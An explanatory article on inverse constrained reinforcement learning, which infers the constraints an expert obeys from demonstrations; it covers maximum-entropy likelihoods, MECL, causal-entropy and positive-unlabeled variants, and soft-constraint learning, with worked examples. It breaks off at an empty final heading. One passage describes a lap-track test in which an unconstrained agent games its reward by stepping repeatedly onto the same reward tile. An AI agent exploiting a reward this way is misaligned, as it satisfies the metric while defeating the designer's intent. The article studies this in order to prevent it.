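# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning in continuous control: neural, Bayesian and soft-constraint methods

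## Inferring constraints from demonstrations when the reward is known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers, from recorded behaviour, the constraints that a demonstrator obeyed. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. The demonstrator, or expert, may be a person or another trained agent. The learner already knows the reward that the expert was pursuing, such as reaching a motorway exit quickly, and must infer what the expert would not do to get it. Typical applications are robot control and driving, where a designer can state the task briefly but would struggle to list every prohibition.

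*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with an agent that earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal. It can cross either of two bridges, and the lower one is the shorter way. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent that trains there on the reward alone will learn to take the lower bridge. If the agent also watches the expert, it can see that the expert gave up reward by taking the longer route and infer that the lower bridge is off limits, without learning why. The evidence for a constraint is always reward that the expert could have earned but did not.

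### The forward problem and its inverse

A state s describes the situation at one moment (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities), and an action a is what the agent does next (a set of motor torques). In continuous control both are lists of real numbers. The dynamics of the environment give the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which has a total reward r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ). The discount factor γ is 1 or a little less, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

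Together these parts form a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) ≥ 0 and a budget ε ≥ 0, and the agent's problem becomes

maximise E[r(τ)] subject to E[c(τ)] ≤ ε, where c(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ).

Costs add up over time as rewards do, so a solver can combine them into r(s,a) − λc(s,a) and treat the result as an ordinary reward. The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on cost. The solver raises λ when the policy's expected cumulative cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when that cost is below the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of expected-cost constraints to this additive structure that costs share with rewards.

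The forward problem is to find a policy π for a given cost function c, whereas the inverse problem is to infer c from the nominal reward r, a set D of expert trajectories, a budget ε and a simulator without constraints. Anwar and colleagues count c as a solution if adding it to the simulator makes the optimal policy generate the trajectories in D. It is often convenient to work with feasibility φ(s,a), which is 1 where an action is allowed and 0 where it is forbidden, and to set c = 1 − φ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, interpret intermediate values of φ as the probability that the action is safe in that state.

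A driver who never goes above 100 km/h may be obeying a limit or may dislike speed, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell which. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, therefore take the reward as given and learn only the constraint. They also fix the budget in advance, which loses nothing if the learned cost may take any size, since doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the same policies within bounds. The nominal reward may be generic, like minimum time to the goal, or come from data. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned one from people crossing an empty floor, and then used it to detect an obstacle in later recordings.

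The learner needs a simulator to find out what an unconstrained agent would have done. The simulator only has to return the next state when the learner tries an action, so the learner doesn't need the equations of motion. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, contrast this approach with constrained inverse optimal control, a neighbouring field whose methods recover constraints from fewer demonstrations but usually need the dynamics in closed form. Learning with a simulator takes a lot of trial and error, some of it in states the expert had good reason to avoid.

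### Hard, soft and chance constraints

Obeying a constraint can mean several things when behaviour is random. Gaurav and colleagues use the rule that an agent may consume at most 3 units of energy. Suppose c(s,a) is the energy consumed by a step, there is no discounting, and a policy consumes 2 units on 80% of its trajectories and 6 units on the other 20%.

| Constraint | Condition | This policy | Holds? |
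| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | P(c(τ) ≤ 3) = 1 | 0.8 | no |
| Soft | E[c(τ)] ≤ 3 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 | yes |
| Chance, at 90% | P(c(τ) ≤ 3) ≥ 0.9 | 0.8 | no |

A hard constraint implies the other two, but a policy can satisfy the soft constraint and violate the chance constraint, or the reverse. For example, a policy that uses 2 units on 95% of trajectories and 30 units on the rest meets the 90% chance constraint but violates the soft one, because its mean is 3.4. The chance constraint limits how many trajectories exceed the budget but not by how much, while the soft constraint limits only the mean, so many trajectories can still exceed the budget.

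In robotics, the chance constraint usually concerns an event rather than a total. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to stay inside a safe set for the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ, and they note that this is not equivalent to any constraint on expected cumulative cost. A constraint on expected cost can still enforce this requirement conservatively. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps guarantees that at least 90% of trajectories are safe. This budget can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that leaves the safe set on 5% of its trajectories, for 20 steps each time, averages one unsafe step per trajectory, which is ten times the budget even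 though 95% of its trajectories are safe.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small example that shows how much variation in behavior a soft constraint allows. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and collect nothing more. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn 5 units of reward on average, but the second does no damage in one episode out of six and more than 5 units in about a third of episodes.

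Many papers on constraint inference use "hard" more narrowly, to mean a budget of zero. Because costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that trajectories incur no cost with probability one, so every state-action pair with a positive cost is forbidden. The energy rule fits this form if the state includes the energy used so far and c is 1 whenever that total is above 3. Anwar and colleagues consider only this case, arguing that safety rules and physical limits are often hard. Gaurav and colleagues object that in a random environment an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. Unlike a hard constraint, a soft one can also allow for noisy sensors and an expert's occasional mistakes.

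### The maximum-entropy likelihood

To infer a constraint, the learner needs a model of how the expert would behave with it and without it. The standard one goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to learn rewards, and Scobee and Sastry adapted it to hard constraints. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward, multiplied by its feasibility:

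P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) · φ(τ) / Z, with φ(τ) = Πₜ φ(sₜ,aₜ).

A single forbidden step makes φ(τ) zero. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) · φ(τ) over all trajectories, so it shrinks as more of them become infeasible. The model describes a good but imperfect expert, whose probability of choosing a feasible trajectory grows exponentially with its reward. A factor β in front of the reward, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the expert favours better trajectories. The model is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic.

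Suppose there are only three trajectories, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the expert only shows B. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so with no constraints P(B) = 2.72/11.11 = 0.245. A has a probability of about two thirds under this model, so a constraint might explain why the expert never shows it. If A is forbidden, P(B) rises to 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. If C is forbidden too, only B remains and P(B) = 1.

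That last step is a problem because the reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so the only way to raise the likelihood is to make Z smaller, and every ban on an undemonstrated trajectory does that. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs is a candidate constraint, the best one always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. In a continuous space, a finite set of demonstrations covers only a finite set of points, so the maximum-likelihood constraint would forbid essentially the whole space.

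### The smallest constraint set that explains the data

The usual remedy is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. One way to do this is to penalize each banned trajectory. With a penalty of 0.5 for each, the toy case gives the following results.

| Banned | P(B) | log P(B) | log P(B) minus charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.245 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
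| C | 0.269 | −1.31 | −1.81 |
| A | 0.731 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |

Banning A raises the log-likelihood by 1.09, which is more than the penalty for adding a constraint. Banning C as well adds only 0.31, which is too little to justify a second constraint. An expert who avoids the best trajectory gives evidence of a constraint, while avoiding the worst is mostly explained by competence. The gap widens as the expert favors high-reward trajectories more strongly, and with β = 3 the two gains become 3.00 and 0.05.

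The size of the charge is still a matter of judgement. Any charge between 0.31 and 1.09 gives the same answer here, but a charge of 0.2 would forbid C. A small set of constraints may also be wrong. If C is really forbidden, the learner has missed a constraint, and an agent following the model above will choose C 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Preferring the smallest set is one way to choose among them. In continuous spaces, where bans can't be counted individually, Anwar and colleagues replace the charge per ban with a term that pulls φ towards 1 on the trajectories they sample.

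### Greedy search over a discrete list

Scobee and Sastry also kept the constraint set small, by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. The candidates are single states, actions and features (a feature is any property that a step can have, such as crossing a patch of coloured floor). The search starts with nothing forbidden. It computes the maximum-entropy policy under the current constraints, then sweeps forward through time to find what share of trajectories would touch each candidate at least once. Among the candidates that no demonstration touches, it forbids the one with the largest share, and repeats. After i rounds, the chosen constraints rule out at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the trajectory probability that the best possible choice of i candidates would rule out. This bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below about 63%.

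The search ends when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the toy case this divergence is −log P(B), so a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as the charge of 0.5. The method uses the KL divergence instead of the raw likelihood because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. As a result, the stopping rule treats ten independent demonstrations that all show B the same as one, even though ten are much better evidence against C (if C were allowed, all ten would show B about 4% of the time).

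On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the search found only real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would almost never have helped reach the goal. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and extra demonstrations produced fewer. With recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle, on a grid of one-foot squares, the search located the obstacle but also forbade three squares outside it. A single recorded violation, even a mistaken one, gives the correct constraint a likelihood of zero and permanently rules it out.

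None of this works for a robot with continuous joint angles and torques. The search has to list its candidates, and a continuous space has infinitely many state-action pairs. Forbidding a single pair has no effect, because a trajectory has probability zero of hitting that exact point. Dividing the space into cells helps only in low dimensions. With ten bins for each number, a state of 18 numbers has 10¹⁸ cells before counting actions. The forward sweep is no easier, because it sums over every state and action at every time step and needs the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for all of them. A physics simulator returns only one next state for each action tried. Anwar and colleagues kept the likelihood but replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that outputs φ(s,a) for any state and action, so what it learns at one point carries over to neighbouring points. They estimated the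 gradient of the likelihood from sampled trajectories.

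## Training a constraint network alongside a constrained policy

Anwar and colleagues called their algorithm inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which has since become the name of the whole field. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) calls it maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL), which avoids the confusion. MECL alternates between two steps until the policy behaves like the expert. The policy step trains a policy to maximize nominal reward under the current constraint network. The constraint step compares that policy's trajectories with the expert's and lowers φ where the policy goes and the expert doesn't, so the policy then has to earn its reward some other way.

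### The likelihood gradient

The constraint network φ_θ(s,a), with weights θ, ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The feasibility φ_θ(τ) of a trajectory is still the product of the values at each step. Because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, one recorded mistake can't rule out the correct constraint, though it could in the greedy search.

With N demonstrations τᵢ and β = 1, the log-likelihood per demonstration is

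L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [r(τᵢ) + log φ_θ(τᵢ)] − log Z_θ, where Z_θ = ∫ exp(r(τ)) φ_θ(τ) dτ.

The rewards don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The difficulty is Z_θ, which integrates over every possible trajectory. But ∇φ = φ ∇log φ, and so

∇log Z_θ = ∫ [exp(r(τ)) φ_θ(τ) / Z_θ] ∇log φ_θ(τ) dτ.

The expression in square brackets is the maximum-entropy probability of τ under the current constraints. The integral is therefore just an average over trajectories from the best policy π_θ under those constraints, and

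∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log φ_θ(τᵢ) − E_{τ∼π_θ}[∇log φ_θ(τ)].

The gradient is the expert's average of ∇log φ minus the policy's average. The learner estimates the policy's average by running the policy in the simulator several times, so it never has to compute Z_θ. The gradient is zero when the two averages are equal, as they are if the policy and the expert produce the same trajectories.

In the three-trajectory example, A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the expert demonstrates only B. If log φ can vary independently for each trajectory, the derivative of the demonstrations' mean log-likelihood with respect to log φ is the trajectory's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the policy. The table gives these derivatives as φ(A) falls, with φ(B) and φ(C) held at 1.

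| φ(A) | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |
| 0.1 | −0.166 | +0.390 | −0.224 |
| 0.01 | −0.019 | +0.283 | −0.264 |

In the first row φ is 1 everywhere. The large negative value for A lowers φ there, because the policy takes A two times in three and the expert never does. In a network, lowering φ at one point tends to lower it nearby as well. The positive value for B can't raise φ(B) above 1, but it counteracts this effect and holds φ up along B's path while φ(A) falls. The downward push on φ(C) is weak at first, but it almost triples as the policy gives up A and takes C more often. If nothing stopped the training, the network would end up forbidding C too, which is the old problem of the likelihood favouring every possible ban.

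Real trajectories have many steps, and log φ(τ) is the sum of log φ(s,a) over them, so every step of A gets the full push of −0.665, including the harmless ones. Steps that A shares with B get both pushes, for a net of +0.090, so the only steps of A pushed down are those where it departs from B. This first comparison doesn't show which of those steps is forbidden, but later policies with shorter detours can narrow it down.

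### The regulariser

The term that Anwar and colleagues add to pull φ towards 1 is

R(θ) = −δ Σ |1 − φ_θ(τ)|,

summed over the demonstrations and the policy's sampled trajectories. The weight δ was 0.5 for one of their robots and 0.6 for the other.

How much this helps depends on how one reads the sum. Liu and colleagues write it as an average over sampled trajectories, like the two halves of the gradient. Read that way, with δ = 0.5, the term halves the first-row pushes on A and C, to −0.333 and −0.045, but reverses neither. This is weaker than a fixed penalty of 0.5 per ban, which was enough to keep C allowed. The policy also protects C somewhat. A policy that strongly favors high-reward trajectories will rarely take C once it can take B (5% of the time if β = 3), so the network gets little push to forbid C.

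### The policy step: PPO-Lagrange

The constraint step needs trajectories from π_θ, and getting them is an ordinary constrained reinforcement-learning problem with cost c = 1 − φ. MECL solves it with PPO-Lagrange, which combines proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a learned Lagrange multiplier:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[r(τ)] + (1/β) H(π) − λ(E[c(τ)] − ε).

The algorithm runs the current policy and records rewards and costs. Two auxiliary networks predict the future reward and the future cost from each state, and comparing their predictions with what happened shows whether an action brought more or less reward and cost than expected. PPO then makes an action more likely if its advantage in reward exceeds λ times its extra cost, and less likely otherwise. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update, since the recorded data describe only the old policy. λ then changes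 by a learning rate times the cost minus the budget. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Anwar and colleagues used for HalfCheetah, one of their two robots, a cost 3 units over budget raises λ by 0.3.

H(π), the entropy of the policy, is the average of −log π(τ) and is higher when the policy spreads its choices more widely. The gradient formula assumes maximum-entropy trajectories, and Anwar and colleagues prove that maximising E[r(τ)] + H(π)/β produces them. In the unconstrained example with β = 1, always taking A scores 2, while choosing in proportion to exp(r) scores log 11.11 = 2.41, the highest possible score.

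Their published settings, however, list the entropy weight 1/β as 0.0 in every experiment. Taken literally, this makes the policy a reward maximiser whose only randomness is what PPO has not yet trained away. The constraint step then no longer follows the exact likelihood gradient, although a low-entropy policy has the useful side effect of leaving C unchanged.

After each policy step, MECL updates the constraint network up to ten times on the same policy samples. The samples become outdated as the network changes, so MECL corrects for this with importance weights and stops the updates early if the mismatch grows too large.

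### Why the budget is small but positive

MECL is meant for hard constraints, which require a budget ε of zero. But a sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, so every step has a small positive cost, even in a plainly safe state. If φ = 0.999 everywhere, a trajectory of 1,000 steps discounted at 0.99 has a cost of about 0.1 under any policy. With ε = 0, every policy would exceed the budget, and λ would rise without limit. Anwar and colleagues therefore say they set ε to a very small positive value, although the settings again list 0.0, which may be rounding.

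The drawback is that the hard constraint becomes a strict soft one. A larger budget allows for imperfect values of φ in safe states, but it also allows more real violations.

### Multiplying feasibility and adding cost

The two steps also combine the network's outputs differently. The constraint step multiplies φ over a trajectory, whereas the policy step sums c = 1 − φ. If φ is always 0 or 1, they agree on which trajectories are allowed, because the product is 1 exactly when the sum is 0. For values in between, they can disagree considerably. Ignoring discounting, the sum is about 1 both for ten steps with φ = 0.9 and for a single step with φ = 0.001. The product is 0.35 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so the single bad step lowers the likelihood far more.

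Liu and colleagues instead define the trajectory cost as −Σₜ log φ(sₜ,aₜ), which gives 1.05 for the ten mild steps and 6.9 for the bad one. Subtracting this cost from the reward and exponentiating the result gives exactly the weight exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) in the likelihood. However, this cost has no upper limit, while 1 − φ can't exceed 1 per step.

Long trajectories make the product hard to interpret as a probability of being safe. If φ = 0.99 at every step, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004, although each step looks almost certainly allowed. The likelihood gradient avoids this problem because it uses the logarithm, but the regulariser's gradient with respect to log φ(τ) is proportional to φ(τ) itself. In the form above, the regulariser therefore has almost no effect on a long trajectory until φ is already very close to 1.

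### The original experiments

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues tested MECL on one small grid and two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged walker Ant. The table lists demonstrations as the number of trajectories times their length.

| Environment | State and action dimensions | Demonstrations | Hidden units in constraint network | Seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
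| Lap track | tile number; two moves | 1 × 200 | 20 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 18; 6 | 10 × 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Ant | 113; 8 | 45 × 500 | 40, 40 | 10 |

The lap track tests for reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. The agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and earns 3 points each time it enters a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to complete clockwise laps. An unconstrained agent instead steps back and forth onto the same dollar tile and outscores the expert, who completes the laps. A constraint on anticlockwise moves is enough to prevent this, because stepping back requires one.

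The robots' reward depends on the distance covered in any direction. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the true constraint forbids every position with x below −3. A test episode ends as soon as the robot crosses this boundary.

One baseline is a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy loss to output 1 on expert data and 0 on data from an unconstrained policy. PPO-Lagrange then uses the classifier's output as φ. The optimal classifier outputs p_E/(p_E + p_π), where p_E is the density of the expert data and p_π that of the policy's data. In the toy example, this is 0.80 for B and 0 for A and C. The output for C is 0 however rarely the policy takes C, so the classifier tends to forbid anything the expert did not do.

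The other baseline adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's and trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. Anwar and colleagues kept the known reward and trained the policy on r(s,a) + log φ(s,a), with the discriminator as φ. This version has no budget or multiplier. If φ = 0.01, the log term subtracts 4.6 from the step's reward, so the policy still gains from a step whose known reward is higher than that. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and no longer marks out a forbidden region. The MECL gradient is zero at that point, so φ stays the same under MECL.

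MECL and the GAIL-style method both matched the expert's reward and violations, while the classifier did much worse. Anwar and colleagues also transferred constraints learned on Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot. Only MECL's constraints allowed expert-level reward after transfer. Both baselines' constraints prevented violations but also hindered the task.

This was good evidence in 2021 that the method could work with 113 state dimensions. But the constraint was easy to learn, even though the network had to find the relevant coordinate among all the others. The constraint is a threshold on that one coordinate, and the unconstrained robot earns its reward by running directly across it, so the demonstrations gave a very clear signal.

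### Random dynamics and causal entropy

The trajectory model fails in stochastic environments because it assumes that an agent chooses whole trajectories, including their random outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a good agent usually declines it. If the model weights each outcome by its probability times exp(r), the certain reward gets a weight of 2.72 and the gamble gets 10.07, almost all of it from the outcome that pays 3. The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 79% of the time, and an expert who keeps declining appears to be obeying a constraint that doesn't exist.

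Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove this assumption by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action given the current state and leaves out the randomness in what happens next. The best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − c(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = (1/β) log ∫ exp(βQ(s,a)) da.

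Q is the long-run value of an action, V is the long-run value of a state, and the expectation is over the next state s′. Q averages good and bad outcomes before the exponential is applied. In the example with β = 1, Q is 1 for the certain reward and 0 for the gamble, so the predicted chance of gambling falls to 27%.

The cost also has a different form. A second network outputs a list of positive features f₁, f₂, … for each state and action, and c is their weighted sum Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(s,a), with one multiplier per feature and no separate φ. With the budget at 0, the multipliers follow the rule

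λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(E_π[fᵢ(τ)] − E_D[fᵢ(τ)])),

where η is a learning rate and E_D is the average over demonstrations. A feature becomes more expensive if it occurs more in the policy's trajectories than in the expert's. A budget of exactly zero causes no trouble here because it applies to the excess over the expert rather than to the total cost. The same comparison trains the feature network. Before that, Baert and colleagues pre-train it to compress its inputs in such a way that a second network can reconstruct them.

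The alternation provably converges when states and actions form a finite table and the policy updates run faster than the multiplier updates. The proof does not cover the neural version. The method also differs less from MECL in practice than in its formulas. MECL's policy trains in a simulator, where it can't control the random outcomes of its actions either, and both methods then compare averages over expert and policy trajectories.

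The methods do differ in a grid world where the environment sometimes ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. As these random moves became more frequent, the causal method earned slightly less reward and broke slightly more constraints. MECL maintained its performance when random moves were rare but did worse as they became more frequent, as did VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over φ. The GAIL-style method always earned the most reward and broke the most constraints. All of these results are averages over five seeds.

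The robot experiments add Swimmer and Walker, which are similar to HalfCheetah and Ant, and an inverted pendulum on a cart. The constraint again forbids movement in the easy direction. The results below are for an entropy weight 1/β of 0.0001, with standard errors over ten seeds. "Violations" is the share of time steps in which the agent breaks the true constraint.

| Robot | Reward | Violations | Reward, no pre-training | Violations, no pre-training |
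| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 7,338 ± 211 | 0 | 7,131 ± 313 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,085 ± 565 | 0 | 3,609 ± 490 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 257 ± 44 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 165 ± 59 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Walker | 1,858 ± 44 | 0 | 1,656 ± 71 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 26 ± 3 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 21 ± 1 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |

Baert and colleagues report higher reward and fewer violations than MECL on HalfCheetah, Walker and the pendulum, and about the same performance on Ant. These robots have deterministic dynamics, so the improvement can't come from better handling of randomness. The learned features are a more likely cause. Pre-training them made a large difference on Swimmer, but little difference beyond the noise on Ant and HalfCheetah. The Swimmer result is also sensitive to the entropy weight, with violations between 0.11 and 0.33 at the three other weights they tried. Even with the best settings, the policy often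 performed worse than the expert.

The pendulum figure is ambiguous because a test run ends at its first violation. A rate of 0.11 could mean that one run in nine fails immediately or that every run fails at about the ninth step.

### Later changes to the loop

Peng and Billard argue that the MECL gradient produces conflicts in states that both the policy and the expert visit, and that these conflicts slow training and can make the network forbid demonstrated states. Suppose a safe stretch of floor accounts for 10% of the expert's steps and 30% of the policy's. The net effect of the gradient is to push φ down there, even though the expert's visits show that the stretch is allowed.

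PUCL treats the demonstrations as labelled safe data and the policy's data as unlabelled, because a trajectory that breaks a constraint also contains many harmless steps. The constraint step first discards policy trajectories that earn less reward than the demonstration from the same starting point, with a margin for an imperfect expert. In the remaining trajectories, it labels a state infeasible if it lies further than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated states. A classifier then learns to separate these states from the demonstrations. The policy step rounds the classifier's output φ, so that the cost c is 0 if φ is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Steps classified as safe therefore have zero cost, which makes a zero budget attainable.

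PUCL also keeps the infeasible states from earlier rounds. In MECL, once the policy stops visiting a forbidden region, the samples no longer include states that keep φ low there, so the network can forget the constraint. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) uses the same kind of memory to prevent this.

In one test, PUCL and MECL used 30 demonstrations to infer a simulated robot arm's speed limit in each direction of movement. The learned and true forbidden regions overlapped by 0.87 for PUCL and 0.77 for MECL, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. PUCL's policy broke the true limit on 3.5% of steps, and MECL's on 28%. PUCL was less precise with obstacles in three dimensions. Its policy entered them on only 0.5% of steps, but more than half of the points its network marked as forbidden were safe.

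The result depends on the distance threshold, which replaces MECL's regulariser as the main choice about how much to forbid. For HalfCheetah, Peng and Billard chose the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were infeasible, which requires knowing a lot about the constraint before learning it.

*ILCL* (2025) keeps the alternation but replaces the constraint network with formulas in temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events. A genetic algorithm searches for the formula that best separates the expert from every policy trained so far, and the policy step maximises reward under that formula. Comparing the expert against all past policies is another way to prevent forgetting. The formulas can also express rules such as "open the door before going through", which φ(s,a) can't unless the state records whether the door has been opened.

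*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on a multi-task version of the loop, which looks for one constraint that explains the expert's behaviour under several rewards. A false constraint that fits one task is less likely to fit them all. The paper then uses the learned constraint to train a control barrier function, which a controller can use to correct an unsafe action before carrying it out.

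A more recent alternative uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) introduces SafeQIL and reports that its safety costs are 30% to 92% lower than those of an unconstrained agent, and lower than MECL's on every task. In the paper's comparisons, VICRL restricts the policy so much that it fails at complex manipulation tasks.

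Zhang and colleagues' method, CF-KKT, removes the policy step from training. It fits a dynamics model to the expert's transitions and trains a constraint network with it. One training signal is the slope of the reward at each demonstrated step. If a small change of action would have earned more reward, a constraint must have stopped the expert from making it. The slope of the constraint should therefore cancel the slope of the reward, after accounting for the dynamics, and the loss penalises any mismatch.

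These conditions only apply at the demonstrated points, so CF-KKT also uses its dynamics model to generate nearby trajectories that would earn more reward, and treats them as examples of infeasible behaviour. These replace the sampled policy trajectories used in MECL, and no robot or simulator has to run them. But the model is trained only on safe expert data, and the generated trajectories are meant to depart from that data. An error in the predicted dynamics could make an unreachable shortcut look like one the expert chose not to take.

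## Learning constraints that hold on average

MECL and most of its successors set the budget at or near zero. A soft constraint lets the expert take some costly steps, so a state the expert visits may still have a cost. Gaurav and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case. Liu and colleagues call the algorithm inverse soft constraint learning (ISCL). Like MECL, it alternates between a policy step and a constraint step, but it compares average costs instead of using a likelihood.

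### The ideal procedure

The learner keeps a set Π of every policy it has found so far, which starts out empty. The policy step solves

maximise E_π[r(τ)] over π, subject to E_π[c(τ)] ≤ ε,

and adds the solution to Π. With π_E as the expert's policy, the constraint step then solves

maximise min_{π∈Π} E_π[c(τ)] over c, subject to E_{π_E}[c(τ)] ≤ ε.

The constraint step raises the lowest cost among the policies in Π as far as it can while keeping the expert within the budget ε. If that lowest cost ends up above ε, every policy in Π is over budget, and the next policy step has to find a new one.

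For example, suppose the three trajectories A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, each have ten steps and no steps in common. Each step costs at most 1, and the budget is 1. The expert always takes B. The learner starts with every step's cost set to zero, and its policies may mix the trajectories in multiples of 10%.

| Round | Best policy within budget | Reward | New cost of A | New cost of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
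| 1 | always A | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | A 10%, B 90% | 1.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | always B | 1 | | |

In round 2 the learner exploits the averaging. B is free, so it can use the whole budget by taking A one time in ten. The constraint step then raises the cost of B to 1, which brings the average cost of this mixture to 1.9, over the budget. Always taking B now uses the whole budget and leaves no room for A, so the learner settles on the expert's behaviour. It has also learned that B costs 1, although the real constraint may just be a ban on A.

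### The convergence theorem

Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert. They assume that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy has the same expected reward as the expert.

The proof is by contradiction. With finitely many policies, the procedure eventually stops finding new ones. The last policy it found is within budget under the final cost function, so the lowest cost of any policy in Π is at most ε. Since the constraint step maximizes that lowest cost, no cost function that keeps the expert within budget can give every policy in Π a cost above ε.

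Now suppose that none of these policies is the expert's. The expert was always within budget, so each policy step could have chosen it, and each policy in Π must earn at least as much. By the uniqueness assumption, each earns strictly more. Gaurav and colleagues then consider the cost function

ĉ(s,a) = ε · r(s,a) / E_{π_E}[r(τ)].

Under ĉ, the expert's expected cost is ε. Every policy in Π has a higher expected reward than the expert and therefore an expected cost above ε, which contradicts the previous paragraph. The argument only works if the budget is positive, because when ε = 0, ĉ is zero everywhere and cannot distinguish between policies.

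The assumptions are stronger than they look. Gaurav and colleagues say that adding a constant to every reward removes negative values without changing which policies are better. This holds if all episodes have the same length, but if an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, a bonus for every step favours taking longer. They justify assuming a finite set of policies by the finite precision of computer numbers. This is correct but gives no useful limit on training time, since a policy with only 1,000 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Uniqueness fails even in the toy example, where choosing A half the time and C the other half also earns 1 on average.

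### Why the theorem does not recover the true constraint

The cost ĉ is the reward on a different scale. With a budget of ε, it requires that a policy's expected reward not exceed the expert's. This constraint contains no information about what the expert was avoiding, but it is enough for the proof. If no other policy has the same expected reward as the expert's, then the expert's policy is the best one the constraint allows.

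In the two-bridge example, where a lion sits on the shorter bridge, ĉ forbids arriving sooner than the expert. An agent could cross the shorter bridge, wait on the far side and arrive at the same time as the expert for the same reward. Only the uniqueness assumption rules this out. Constraints are also often learned so that they can be reused on a new task with a different reward, and this rule would be useless there.

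The theorem therefore guarantees imitation in the original task, but other cost functions would also produce that imitation, and the procedure does not favour the true one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) also shows, with theory and experiments, that constraint learning recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures. For example, a good driver avoids both hitting a wall and approaching it too fast to brake, so the learned constraint rules out both. Which speeds are too fast depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another.

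### The practical algorithm

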